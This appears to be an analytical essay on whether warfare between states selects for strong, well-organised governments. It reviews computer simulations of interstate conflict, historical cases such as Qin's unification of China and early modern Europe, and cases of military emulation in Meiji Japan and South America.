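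Since 1945, conquest has been rare and many more states have become democracies, so Rendall's rule implies that domestic competition should matter more now than it did in 1900. The rarity of conquest also makes Russia harder to explain, because Rendall attributes Russian expansionism to an ideology that helped the country survive as a great power in harsher times. If selection among states has been weak for eighty years, something inside Russia must have preserved that ideology, such as schools and an army that pass it on, or rulers who gain support by appealing to it.

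## What happens when selection among states is simulated?

Researchers can't rerun the past eighty years with more frequent conquest to see whether more states would have come to resemble Russia, but they can simulate competition among states. In a computer model, they can set how often states fight and what the winners take, run the same history many times, and count which kinds of state survive. Because the results follow from the chosen rules, a simulation can show that selection would produce a pattern under certain conditions, but historical evidence is needed to show that it did.

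### One empire or several great powers

In 1977 Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka placed states on a grid of hexagons and let them conquer one another's territory. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll extended the approach in a 1990 book on realpolitik. If states in such a model can never split, their number can only fall. The question is then whether several states survive or only one.

The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman simulated selection among states in *Emergent Actors* (1997). According to Lazer's 2001 review of the book, the simulation uses a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each of which begins as a tiny state. Some of the 400 states are predators, and the others only defend what they have. In each period every state receives a random quantity of resources for attack and defence. A predator attacks a neighbour if its total resources are greater by a set ratio, and conquers territory if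 it also has a large enough local advantage. Cederman could run the simulation thousands of times under different rules for decisions and victories.

Realists usually expect defensive alliances and military conditions that favor defense to keep any one state from dominating. In Cederman's model, both made a single empire more likely. They slowed down all predatory states, so when one did grow large, it had no large rivals to stop it.

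An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose ten separate parts of the grid can each produce one large predator. If attacking is easy and each part has an 80 percent chance of producing one, several will almost certainly appear and block one another. If strong defences cut that chance to 10 percent, there is a 35 percent chance that no large predator appears. But if any do appear, there is a 59 percent chance that only one does, surrounded only by small states.

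This result conflicts with Waltz's expectation that balancing would defeat bids for hegemony. But Lazer doubts that it applies to a world that already has a few great powers, which is the world Waltz wrote about. There is good reason for this doubt. Strong defences help the lone predator in Cederman's model by preventing rivals from growing, but in the Europe of 1815 the rivals had already grown, so strong defences would have protected them. Lazer suggests checking whether alliances still favour hegemony in only those runs where several great powers emerge.

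Lazer also points out that real expansion meets physical and ethnic boundaries, as the unifications of Germany and Italy did. Cederman tried a version in which larger states extract fewer resources for their size, but left mountains and nationalities out of this model.

A small technical choice can also decide a simulation's outcome. In Cederman's model a state's resources are the sum of what its squares produce independently, so good and bad luck average out in large states. Suppose each square's output is normally distributed with a mean of 10 units and a standard deviation of 3, and a predator attacks when it has 30 percent more than its neighbour. If two predators have one square each, each has a 27 percent chance of reaching that margin in a given period. If they have 100 squares each, the chance is less than one in a billion. The two large predators would stay at peace indefinitely,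 but only because the programmer made each square's output independent of the others.

Lazer had seen how fragile such results can be. At a summer school, Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial life, asked students to stand in a 10 by 10 grid and act out the Game of Life, in which each cell switches on or off depending on its neighbours. The game produces intricate patterns on a computer, but the patterns fell apart because some student always made a mistake, and Langton gave up after almost an hour. Governments make mistakes too, so we can learn little about them from a result that holds only if every state follows its rule perfectly. Lazer thinks Cederman checked alternative versions of his model more thoroughly than most modellers do, and Cederman warned readers not to be too confident that the results were robust.

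### The societies with the most to spend on conflict

Cederman's simulation concerns how many powers survive, while the economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica ask which institutions the survivors will have. They use evolutionary game theory to calculate which arrangement a system of competing types will be in most of the time.

In *Anti-Malthus*, Levine and Modica (2013) model societies that expand through conflict. In their model, the institutions that tend to prevail in the long run generate a large amount of "free resources" and direct them towards state power. Free resources are the output left after a society has fed its people and given them enough reason to work. An evolutionary theory based on Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows until most people live at subsistence would instead predict that the most populous societies win. Levine and Modica argue that such a theory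 overlooks expansion through conflict.

Three invented societies show the difference:

| | Population | Output per person | Consumption per person | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 4 million | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 million |
| Comfortable | 0.5 million | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.25 million |
| Taxed | 1 million | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1 million |

The crowded society has the most people and the comfortable one has the best life, but the taxed society can field the largest army. It loses that advantage if its elite spends 80 percent of the surplus on palaces, because this leaves only 0.2 million for the state, less than either rival has. Success in conflict therefore depends on who controls the surplus as well as on wealth and population, which connects this theory with Rendall's argument about competition inside states.

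The result depends on what happens over a very long time. Suppose two societies alternate in dominating a region. The stronger one loses control only after three defeats in a row, and the weaker one after two. In each period, the chance of a defeat is 1 percent. The stronger society will dominate for about a million periods at a stretch and the weaker for about 10,000, so the stronger is in control 99 percent of the time. As defeats become rarer, its share approaches 100 percent. A small advantage can therefore lead to near-permanent hegemony in such models. But if each period is a year, the weaker society could easily dominate for longer than all of recorded history before the stronger one replaced it. We may therefore learn little about the two centuries since 1816 from a long-run result.

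Outsiders can change the outcome. In an earlier version of the theory, Levine and Modica (2011) find that hegemony is present less of the time as outside influence grows. One of their examples is England, which could intervene on the Continent while the sea protected it from conquest. Levine and Modica (2016) conclude that without outside help the weak are generally defeated and peace follows, but that strong enough intervention can keep the strong from dominating them.

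This seems to contradict Cederman's model, in which defensive alliances made hegemony more likely. The results may differ because of who helps. An alliance of small neighbours can hold back a growing predator yet be too weak to stop one that is already large. A strong outsider can oppose both, and it does not depend on its allies to survive.

Levine and Modica (2022) find three possible outcomes in *Survival of the Weakest*. The first is hegemony by an extractive society, in which an elite takes much of what others produce. The second is a balance of power among extractive societies. The third is a balance of power among inclusive societies, which is the best outcome for innovation. They assume that extractive societies have the advantage in a direct fight, so if inclusive societies prevailed, the weakest would have survived.

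Levine and Modica use this to explain why western countries came to dominate the world. They trace it to two events in China: the invention of the cannon, which later allowed weaker, inclusive societies to survive in Europe, and the arrival of Genghis Khan, after which the strongest prevailed in China itself. Two events are a thin basis for explaining the histories of two regions that also differed in geography, religion and much else. The model is more useful for a narrower point. If the same kind of conflict can end with either extractive or inclusive states, knowing that states fight is not enough to predict which institutions will win.

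### Warfare and the spread of large states

The models described so far use invented worlds. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues instead ran their model on a map of Africa, Europe and Asia and compared the results with history from 1500 BC to AD 1500. They divided the map into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres, each with its own elevation and type of land. Every farming square starts as an independent polity, their term for any self-governing political unit.

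The competing traits are norms and institutions that help very large numbers of strangers cooperate, such as professional bureaucracies, formal education and trust between ethnic groups. Turchin and colleagues call them ultrasocial. These traits take resources to maintain, so the model makes a community much more likely to lose one than to gain one. If the chance of gaining a trait is 1 in 10,000 per step and the chance of losing it is 20 in 10,000, only about 5 percent of communities will have it in the long run unless something else favours it. This built-in decay has the same effect as the domestic politicians who undo a larger army.

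Warfare is what favours the traits. Every border square gets a chance to attack a neighbour chosen at random. A polity's power depends on its size and its ultrasocial traits:

P = 1 + βUS

- S is the number of squares in the polity.
- U is the average number of ultrasocial traits in them.
- β is a constant that sets how much the traits add to power.

The defender gets a bonus for high ground. The attack then succeeds with this probability, or fails for certain if the attacker is weaker:

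(P_attacker − P_defender) / (P_attacker + P_defender)

If β is 1 and both polities average two traits, a polity of 10 squares attacking one of 5 squares on flat land has a power of 21 against the defender's 11, which gives the attack a 31 percent chance of success. If the attacker instead averages four traits, its power rises to 41 and its chance to 58 percent.

The winner annexes the square and may also replace its culture, giving the conquered community all the victor's traits. Military technology, such as chariots and cavalry, makes replacement more likely, and mountains make it less likely. The technology starts in the squares beside the Eurasian steppe, where horse-riding nomads lived, and gradually spreads outwards. A polity ends when it loses all its squares or breaks up into separate communities. Large polities are more likely to break up, and those with many ultrasocial traits are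 less likely to.

Turchin and colleagues averaged 20 runs and calculated how often each square belonged to a large state in each of three 1,000-year eras. They compared the results with historical maps of states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. The model accounted for 65 percent of the variation across 7,941 data points (R² = 0.65). In both the simulation and the historical data, large states appeared first in Mesopotamia, Egypt and north China, and later in areas farther from the steppe.

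When Turchin and colleagues removed the effect of military technology on cultural replacement, so that conquest was equally decisive everywhere on flat land, R² fell to 0.16. When they kept the effect but scattered the technology at random instead of starting it near the steppe, R² was 0.17. These comparisons support the idea that where warfare was most intense helps explain where large states arose. They do not measure how many large states would have arisen without warfare, because the researchers did not run a version without it.

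The fit also calls for some caution because the modellers chose the parameter values partly by searching for ones that matched the historical data. Only four of the model's 12 adjustable parameters matter much, and R² stays around 0.5 or higher over a broad range of values. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of values, but that doesn't show that the model's rules are right.

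### When attackers choose weaker neighbours

*Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (Madge, Colavizza and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the model independently and then changed one rule. In the original, a border square attacks in a random direction. In the "greedy" version, a polity is more likely to attack a weaker neighbour. If its neighbours have powers of 2, 4 and 8, it picks them 57, 29 and 14 percent of the time, respectively.

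The table gives R² for each version.

| Version | 1500–500 BC | 500 BC–AD 500 | AD 500–1500 | All eras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin and colleagues, full model | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| No effect of elevation | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| No effect of military technology on replacement | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Military technology starts in random places | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
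| Madge and colleagues, same rules | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.49 | – |
| Madge and colleagues, greedy attacks | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.26 | – |

The replication succeeded, so the original result was not a programming error. With greedy attacks, however, large polities soon covered nearly all the available land, including parts of sub-Saharan Africa where few large states are recorded. The starting location of military technology then hardly mattered, because attackers could grow without it by conquering weak neighbours.

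Mearsheimer's great powers weigh the odds before they attack. Greedy polities come closer to that than random ones do, yet the greedy version fits history worse, which is a difficulty for his theory. But the model leaves out most of what stops a real conqueror, such as the cost of supplying an army or the risk that a third state will attack while the army is away. The random rule probably makes up for these omissions by slowing expansion to about the right speed, so its better fit is not good evidence that ancient rulers picked their enemies at random. Madge and colleagues consider random attacks unrealistic, and suggest making the choice of target depend on terrain, military factors and historical memory.

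Madge and colleagues also found that the model reproduces averages much better than individual states. Over many runs, the places where large states had been common matched historical population fairly well on average, with an R² of up to 0.75 for the fifteenth century. The match with recorded battles was poor across the whole map and reached about 0.4 at best in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, where records are better. No single run produced anything like the real Roman Empire. Most of the time, small polities, many of them only one square, held most of the land where Rome had ruled.

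In the simulation, every polity has at least a 5 percent chance of breaking up at each two-year step, and so at most an 8 percent chance of lasting a century. This is one reason the model can get the frequency of large states about right while being wrong about how long each one lasts. That error matters for the evolutionary argument because selection works through the survival and defeat of particular states. A later model by James Bennett, which Madge and colleagues discuss, adds population pressure and internal collapse. It matches the total area and population of large states well but is no better at reproducing the shapes of individual ones.

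### Elimination, merger and foresight

Turchin and colleagues describe the key mechanism in their model as the elimination of societies that fail to acquire or keep ultrasocial institutions. But the model's rule for cultural replacement changes a conquered square's list of traits in the same way whether the conqueror kills or expels the inhabitants, converts them to a new religion, or replaces their educated elite. Military technology spreads between neighbours without conquest, much as real states eagerly adopted chariots and cavalry, so even in this model the pace of selection depends on copying.

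States can also grow by agreement, as Prussia did when its smaller neighbours joined it in 1866. *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation* (McDonald and Galambos, 2024) models political units that can first integrate cooperatively and then come into conflict. It uses repeated random trials to compare rates of war and state formation as ideology, population, tax rates and the costs of war vary. In a model where territory changes hands only by force, every large state must have been a successful conqueror, so we can't use such a model to learn how many real large states were.

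Researchers could use simulations to rule out explanations as well as to show that they are possible. The review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* covers the mathematical study of long-run history and lists thirteen works whose main contribution is a formal model. It identifies one of them, by Dániel Kondor and Turchin, as the clearest case of a model that refutes a hypothesis. Kondor and Turchin tested whether exhausted soil could explain the booms and busts of early farming populations, and concluded that it could not.

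Selection among states could be tested in a similar way. Rulers near the steppe might have seen what mounted raiders did to their neighbours and built bureaucracies and larger armies on purpose. Strong states would still appear first near the steppe and later farther away, so a map of large states might look much as it does under selection, but the histories behind it would differ. If bureaucracy spread mainly through conquest, a typical region should have acquired it after a more cooperative neighbour took the region over. If it spread mainly through foresight, many states should have built a bureaucracy while still independent, some of them before they had lost a war.

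## Has war favoured stronger states in history?

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war". The first half can mean two things. War may push governments to reform, because they need more soldiers and more taxes to pay for them. Or it may destroy states that have not reformed and leave those that have, whatever their reasons for reforming. Both processes would make strong governments more common, but only the second does so by eliminating states.

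### Does war cause reform or select for it?

In an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage, T. Greer defends the second claim by comparing three long periods of warfare: China's Warring States period (471–221 BC), Japan's Sengoku period (1467–1603), and Europe between 1453 and 1816. In all three, the collapse of a large empire had left hundreds of small political units, where nobles kept private forces and people owed loyalty to several lords at once. By the end, far fewer states remained. They had bureaucracies that could tax and conscript millions of people, and massed infantry had replaced small forces of noble cavalry.

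Greer denies that war caused these changes directly. Governments often reformed in peacetime, for economic or legal reasons, and some modern countries have been through terrible wars without becoming stronger. In Greer's analogy, a whole population of hares becomes white in a snowy place because white hares survive there more often, not because snow turns any individual hare white. Similarly, a king might set up a land register to settle disputes, and his grandson might find that it also helps to pay for an army.

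But the date of a reform is weak evidence about its cause. Prussia was at peace with France when it began to abolish serfdom in 1807 and rebuilt its army over the next few years, but it made these reforms because Napoleon had crushed it in 1806. The two claims can also both be true. Arctic hares in the south of their range turn from grey-brown in summer to white in winter, an ability that selection has given them. War might likewise favour states that are good at reforming when in danger.

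Elimination also requires that some states failed, and a reader of the essay asked which ones had. Greer pointed to the Hanseatic League, an association of trading cities in northern Europe, and to the Buddhist leagues that fought the warlords of Sengoku Japan. Neither form of organisation survived. But a short list of failures can't show whether loosely organised states failed more often than others.

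### How Qin conquered China

Qin, which unified China in 221 BC, is the clearest case of a reformed state eliminating its rivals. According to Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, every Chinese state that tried to dominate the others had failed for more than three centuries. Qin was then one of the weaker great powers, and between 419 and 385 BC it lost important territory to its neighbour Wei. In 356 BC it began a series of reforms:

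- Officials appointed on merit replaced the nobility in the administration.
- A hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages allowed the court to reach individual households.
- The state gave land to all registered men, then taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence.
- It introduced universal conscription. Victorious soldiers could receive land, honours and servants, while deserters faced torture or death.

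Qin started only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC. Between 356 and 221 BC it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those 51. If Qin had had an even chance of winning each war, the probability of winning at least 47 would be about one in eight billion, so luck alone is not a plausible explanation. But Qin chose when and whom to attack, and each conquest gave it more land and men for the next war, so the 51 wars were not independent tests of its reforms.

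Between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered its last six rivals and turned them into prefectures and counties of its own. Eliminating these states spread Qin's institutions across China but did not create them. They came from earlier reforms, which Qin began about thirty years after its defeats by Wei. War seems to have prompted the reforms, and Qin copied much of their content from earlier programmes, especially Wei's.

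The rivals had tried many of the same measures, but less thoroughly. Hui argues that they failed to catch up because Qin did not become the obvious threat until 284 BC, when an alliance crushed Qi, the other leading power. By then every rival except Zhao had suffered heavy defeats, and Qin made recovery harder by slaughtering defeated armies.

Hui credits Qin's victory partly to its institutions, but also to its rivals' disunity and its own use of lies and bribes. Qin's 51 wars met with only eight allied responses, partly because its neighbours were busy fighting one another. After an alliance defeated it in 247 BC, Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the alliance's commander wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and no effective alliance formed again. Hui thinks the outcome may have remained open until then. Because Qin is a single case, we can't tell how much of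 its success came from institutions such as household registers and how much from bribery.

### War and territory in Europe

War put similar pressure on European rulers, but many responded in the opposite way. France and the Habsburgs, the great rivals of the sixteenth century, hired mercenaries, borrowed more than they could sustain and sold public offices. Hui calls these measures "self-weakening expedients", because they raised an army quickly but left the state in debt and with officials it could hardly control.

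France and the Habsburgs were slow to reform, yet they remained great powers for a long time despite being badly organised. This suggests that war neither reliably caused governments to reform nor quickly eliminated badly organised states. They could last partly because each had an equally exhausted opponent, which fits Alchian's point that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors.

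*War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) tested Tilly's claim by matching 346 wars between states with maps of Europe's borders from 1490 to 1790. The number of states fell only from 263 to 215, but the chance that two randomly chosen places belonged to the same state rose from 9 to 23 percent because the great powers expanded. Larger states gained more territory than smaller ones, and the difference was much greater in wartime. War by itself was only weakly associated with state death. In Europe, then, war favoured larger states much more by helping them grow than by eliminating other states.

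Some territorial growth was peaceful. Prussia gained most of its new territory through war, but France made slightly more than half of its gains without war, and marriages accounted for much of the Habsburgs' early expansion. These figures probably understate the role of force, because Cederman and colleagues count a gain as peaceful unless the two states had fought each other, even if a ruler gave up the land out of fear.

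Past success in war also predicted further gains, as it should if each conquest makes the next easier. But the effect became indistinguishable from zero once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between countries. Something lasting, such as location, may explain why the same states kept winning.

More territory does not imply better government, either. The Habsburg and Russian empires expanded the most before the French Revolution, although they were slow to bring their lands under direct rule. The European evidence better supports the claim that war favoured large states than the claim that it favoured well-organised ones.

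### Ten thousand years of weapons and states

Greer chose three regions where strong states arose. A fairer test would also include places where they did not. Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information, makes such a test possible. It covers 373 societies in 35 areas around the world, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution, and records their condition at 100-year intervals.

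In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used Seshat to study what drives military technology. They gave each society a score based on 46 items, such as types of armour, projectiles and fortifications, and used conditions in one century to predict the score in the next.

| Condition in one century | Effect on military technology a century later |
|---|---|
| Spread of iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
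| World population | 0.039 |
| Linguistic similarity to well-armed societies | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
| Farm productivity | 0.020 |

If two areas were otherwise equal but one was a standard deviation higher on the spread of iron and cavalry, its score would be 0.047 standard deviations higher a century later. This effect is small, but such effects add up because societies usually keep the weapons they have. The effect of farming did not hold up in every check.

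A society's own population, territory and institutions had no detectable effect on its military technology. This counts against a simple cycle in which strong states develop better weapons and so become stronger still. Arabia, for example, adopted much of Eurasia's military technology around AD 300, when its societies were still fairly small.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, then asked what makes societies large and complex. They tested 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, class divisions and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, in more than 100,000 combinations. Only farming and warfare consistently predicted larger societies, longer chains of command and more specialised government. The spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest effect. For the size of societies, the best model was:

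Scale(t+1) = −0.24 + 1.2 Scale(t) − 0.04 Scale(t)² + 0.10 Agri + 0.00002 AgriLag + 0.16 IronCav + ε

- Scale combines a society's population, its territory and the population of its largest settlement. One extra unit means ten times the size, and a value of 6 corresponds to about a million people.
- t counts centuries.
- Agri is farm productivity in tonnes per hectare.
- AgriLag is the number of years since farming became common in the area.
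- IronCav is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry and 2 for one with both.
- ε is random error.

Suppose a society harvests 1 tonne per hectare, has farmed for 3,000 years, and has neither iron nor cavalry. If we ignore random error, its Scale settles at 4.56, or about 36,000 people. If iron and cavalry then arrive and nothing else changes, the society doubles within a century and is nine times its old size after four centuries. Its Scale eventually levels off at 6, or about a million people. These figures are rough because the published coefficients are rounded. They fit the history of Eurasia reasonably well, since empires of about 3 million square kilometres appeared in each major region three or four centuries after cavalry did.

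Turchin and colleagues interpret their results as selection. They argue that deadlier weapons made defeat more dangerous and that war weeded out badly organised societies. But their model does not count the societies that disappeared, so its coefficients cannot distinguish the elimination of badly organised societies from reforms by rulers who foresaw the danger. Their weapons study also does not separate cases in which a society adopted a technology from cases in which a conqueror imposed it.

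Horses may also have enlarged states by carrying soldiers, supplies and messages. The 2022 study itself partly attributes the Aztec Empire's small size to the need to move everything on foot, and notes that the Incas, who had llamas, built the only very large empire in the Americas. Such transport would help a large state even if its badly organised neighbours survived.

Dating causes a further problem. If two changes both happened between observations a century apart, researchers cannot tell which came first. They can also miss short-lived states. The unified Qin empire lasted from 221 to 206 BC, so anyone who looked at China only in 300 and 200 BC would miss it. The records are also uneven, because large literate states leave more evidence than small ones. Seshat's researchers count a weapon as absent if they have no evidence that a society used it, so some complex societies may look better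 armed than their neighbours only because we know more about them.

Neighbouring societies are also not independent cases. If France and Italy both inherited weapons from Rome, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Both studies deal with it by including the influence of other areas, with more weight given to areas that are nearby or have related languages. In the weapons study, language mattered but distance did not.

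These controls help, but the evidence still comes from a single case. People invented mounted warfare only once, and it spread outwards from the steppe over many centuries. Anything else that travelled the same routes at about the same time could produce a similar correlation. Agreement among studies also provides less support than it seems to, because six of the eight quantitative works on social complexity in the review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* draw on Seshat. Turchin's 2013 simulation is not a fully independent check either, since it was built on the assumption that warfare spreading from the steppe drove the growth of states.

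Cavalry did not strengthen governments everywhere, and a weapon that helps build an empire may not help its government last. Political Science Now's *Why Some Old Eurasian Societies Developed Strong Governments and Others Didn't* describes Daniel Steven Smith's study of Eurasia from 1000 to 1799. Smith found that the style of warfare, including steppe cavalry, combined with rules of succession to give some regions secure rulers and others short, violent reigns and weaker states.

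### European armies overseas

Many historians have argued that constant war gave Europe better guns, better tactics and stronger states, and that this "military revolution" allowed Europeans to conquer other continents. If so, European expansion would be good evidence that competition produces strength. But Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, argues that the practices that defined the revolution were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he adds that massed musketeers protected by pikemen hardly ever fought outside Europe, and that tiny expeditions carried out most of the expansion.

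Sharman argues that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution with the help of local allies and, above all, by deferring to stronger powers. When Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521, most of the soldiers on the winning side were indigenous enemies of the Aztecs. In Japan, Dutch merchants accepted confinement to a small island in Nagasaki harbour to keep trading.

This makes early European conquests poor evidence for the strength of European states. Later victories, such as Britain's conquest of Benin in 1897, cannot supply that evidence either, because by then Europeans also had the products of the Industrial Revolution. Selection could still have operated within Europe, because fitness depends on the environment, and a formation that wins battles in Flanders may be of no use in a Mexican city.

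Sharman also doubts that rulers learn reliably from war or that war reliably selects effective armies. Rulers in this period often attributed victory and defeat to God, which would have made it harder to work out which weapons and tactics were effective. Opponents who used irregular tactics often gave Europeans more trouble than those who adopted European methods. Europe's empires have since collapsed, so whether Europe "won" depends on the period considered.

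Critics reply that a ruler who thanks God for a victory can still buy better cannon. They also think Sharman underrates European finance and sea power. After the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the British East India Company took control of Bengal's taxes, and by the 1790s it had more revenue than any Indian power. Mysore, a kingdom in southern India, tried to build a strong navy but could not match the British at sea, and the Company defeated it in 1799. The critics are convincing about late eighteenth-century India, but their example does little to support the older explanation of the Spanish victory in Mexico in 1521.

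### When one state wins

Waltz expected other states to defeat any bid for hegemony. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. Hui co-wrote the article, so its Chinese case and Hui's own study of Qin should not count as separate evidence. The companion volume, *Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), includes the ancient Middle East between 900 and 600 BC, where other states failed to stop Assyria from becoming dominant.

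If one state often wins outright, competition among states can end the anarchy that produced it. Selection could explain how Qin defeated its rivals, but after 221 BC Qin had no rivals left within the old system. A theory of selection therefore gives no reason by itself to expect lasting competition among several powers. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva blog post about a review of four books on the balance of power, allows at most a weak version of the theory, which separates the mechanisms Waltz described from his predictions about their results. States may arm, ally and copy one another as he expected, and one of them may still conquer the rest.

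Government may also weaken once a state's rivals are gone. Greer suggests that the Warring States were arguably more centralised than the Chinese empires that followed, and that the warlord Nobunaga's state in sixteenth-century Japan was more centralised than the Tokugawa regime that later ruled the whole country. We would expect this if competition among equals had kept governments strong. But a large empire is harder to run from one capital than a kingdom, so size may explain much of the difference.

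Qin's empire collapsed 15 years after unification, when heavy taxes, forced labour and military service provoked rebellions. Qin would have seemed the fittest state in China in 221 BC, but might have seemed a failure by 206 BC. Yet the Han dynasty kept much of its administrative system, so Qin's administrative practices were very successful even though its empire was short-lived.

If states fight until only one is left, there will be a winner even if they were all identical, and historians can later find virtues in it. A reader of Greer's essay argued that England and France had been remarkably resilient since about AD 1000. Greer objected that this was "picking winners post hoc", saying that nobody in 1000 had reason to choose England over Scotland, or France over Venice.

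Qin is a somewhat better example, because its reforms came more than a century before its final conquests. But its rivals had adopted parts of the same programme and were still conquered, so Qin's survival does not show which of its reforms, if any, were responsible.

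## Do states adapt by copying instead of dying?

Qin conquered Wei in 225 BC, but China was later governed through institutions Qin had copied from Wei. Emulation, or deliberate copying, can spread a practice even when no state disappears.

Emulation is a form of Lamarckian adaptation, because a state acquires a trait during its own life and then passes it on. A state that reforms its army keeps the reform, and its neighbours can copy it the next year. A blacksmith's children, by contrast, do not inherit the strong arms their parent developed at the anvil.

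### Convergence without deaths

Waltz expected competition to make states more alike, yet he knew that few of them die. States can become more alike without many dying if they copy one another. Copying may even explain why deaths are rare, since conquerors find few easy victims if most governments reform in time.

With that defence, neorealists could treat many deaths as evidence of harsh competition and few deaths as evidence that states have adapted to it, so no death rate could count against the theory. A neorealist who relies on copying needs another test, and the obvious one is whether states copy more, and faster, when they are in more danger.

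Copying also makes the theory less Darwinian. Mutations arise whether or not an organism needs them, and selection then preserves the few that help. A government that sends officers to study the army that won the last war is looking for something useful, so its foresight produces much of the adaptation that selection produces in biology. In the Price equation, with states as the units, change through copying belongs to the transmission term. A theory that depends on foresight must also assume that governments observe and reason fairly well, an assumption Waltz had hoped to avoid.

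To copy another state's success, a government must notice it, work out what caused it, find the money to do the same, and overcome opposition from people at home who would lose from the change. If it has an 80 percent chance of managing each step, and the chances are independent, it has only a 41 percent chance of managing all four.

### Japan after 1853

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open relations with the United States. Japan's central government, the Tokugawa shogunate, had no national army and relied on samurai units and troops from dozens of domains, each under its own lord. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia. In *Imitation Game*, Laksmana (2019) traces how Japan's armed forces changed between 1853 and 1905.

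Some Japanese already knew a good deal about Western weapons when Perry's ships arrived. For two centuries the Dutch had been the only Europeans allowed to trade with Japan, and Japanese scholars had learned Dutch, at first mainly to read about medicine. Books on military subjects made up about 12 percent of the Western books translated between 1720 and 1799, and about 41 percent of those translated between 1861 and 1867.

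Working out whom to copy was harder. The shogunate began with the Dutch, who sent 22 instructors to help set up a naval school at Nagasaki. Officials then realised that the Dutch navy was no longer strong enough to be their main model, and by 1868 the shogunate had sent seven missions to America and Europe to gather information. The government that replaced it chose France as the model for its army and Britain for its navy. French advisers taught officers to command units from a company up to a brigade, but nothing larger. When the army had to put down a large rebellion in 1877, it had no unified general staff to plan the campaign. The army later turned to Germany, and from 1885 a Prussian major, Jacob Meckel, taught at the Japanese war college.

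Japan paid its foreign instructors under commercial contracts, so the government could choose what to learn and from whom. Other costs were much larger. The shogunate began a shipyard for steam warships that its successors had to finish. The 1877 rebellion alone cost the government more than 40 million yen, almost sixty times what the rebels spent.

The most dangerous obstacle was opposition at home. A mass army of commoners would have undermined the samurai, so the shogunate only partly reformed its military, and the academy it opened in 1856 taught archery and fencing alongside gunnery. Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Choshu, were also buying Western weapons. Laksmana finds that after Perry's visit the shogunate and the domains armed more in expectation of fighting one another than of fighting foreigners. In 1868 and 1869 forces led by Satsuma and Choshu overthrew the shogunate in the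 emperor's name. The new government abolished the domains and introduced conscription. The rebels of 1877 were samurai from Satsuma, and many of them also had Western rifles and training, but the government had more resources of every kind.

Japan is therefore only partly a case of copying. The state survived, but better-armed rivals removed the regime. Someone who counted regimes could call that elimination, but it explains only who governed. The victors later chose French drill, British ships and German staff work through study and argument, without a rival Japanese government having to fall each time.

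The results took about a generation to appear. In 1874 Japan sent an expedition to Taiwan with American advisers and chartered foreign ships, and one body of several hundred soldiers needed almost as many labourers to cook and dig for it. Twenty years later a trained conscript army with a general staff defeated China. About half of the 684 generals and admirals in Laksmana's data had studied Western subjects, and those who had were more likely to retire at the highest ranks, which suggests that the armed forces rewarded the new knowledge. But men from Satsuma and Choshu, two domains that had Westernised early, dominated the senior posts at first, so connections may explain some of the link.

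Korea reformed later and less, and Japan annexed it in 1910. That looks like the penalty neorealists would predict, but Korea also lay between larger rivals, and Fazal found that states in that position died most often.

### Prussian armies in South America

Showing that danger causes copying takes more than one success story. *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (Resende-Santos, 2007) extends neorealism to explain why countries copy one another's military systems, and tests the idea on Argentina, Brazil and Chile. All three copied the German army in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. According to a review quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), Prussia's victory over France in 1870–71 made its army the model, and each country copied it out of fear of the other two.

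Chile moved first. In 1885, after beating Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–1883), it hired a German captain, Emil Körner, to remake its officer training. Chile did this as the winner, though selection theorists usually expect the loser to change. It had good reason to prepare for another war, because Peru and Bolivia wanted their land back and it had a dispute with Argentina over their long border.

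Argentina eventually responded to Chile's military reforms, as neorealists would expect, but it relied on its old army for a decade after they began, which is a long time to leave a threat unanswered. Its economy grew by about 5 percent a year between 1870 and 1914, and it could easily have paid for a new army. Resende-Santos's chapter *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* attributes the delay to something other than money. By 1896 Argentina's war minister was warning that a country could no longer improvise an army. Argentina hired a German mission in 1899 and introduced conscription in 1901, a year after Chile.

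The Prussian model then spread to countries that had little contact with Prussia. Colombia, Ecuador and Venezuela hired Chilean advisers, who taught what Körner had taught them. This is among the clearest lines of descent in international politics, though earlier copying between armies complicates it. Peru hired French officers, whose own army had copied Prussia after 1870, and Prussia had borrowed from Napoleon after 1806.

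Money and danger seem to have mattered together. Chile's armed forces grew from an average of 9,400 men in 1870–1899 to 24,900 in 1900–1929, and Argentina's from 11,600 to 29,000, during an export boom that brought both governments new revenue. Paraguay was much poorer, and its forces grew only from 1,400 to 2,700.

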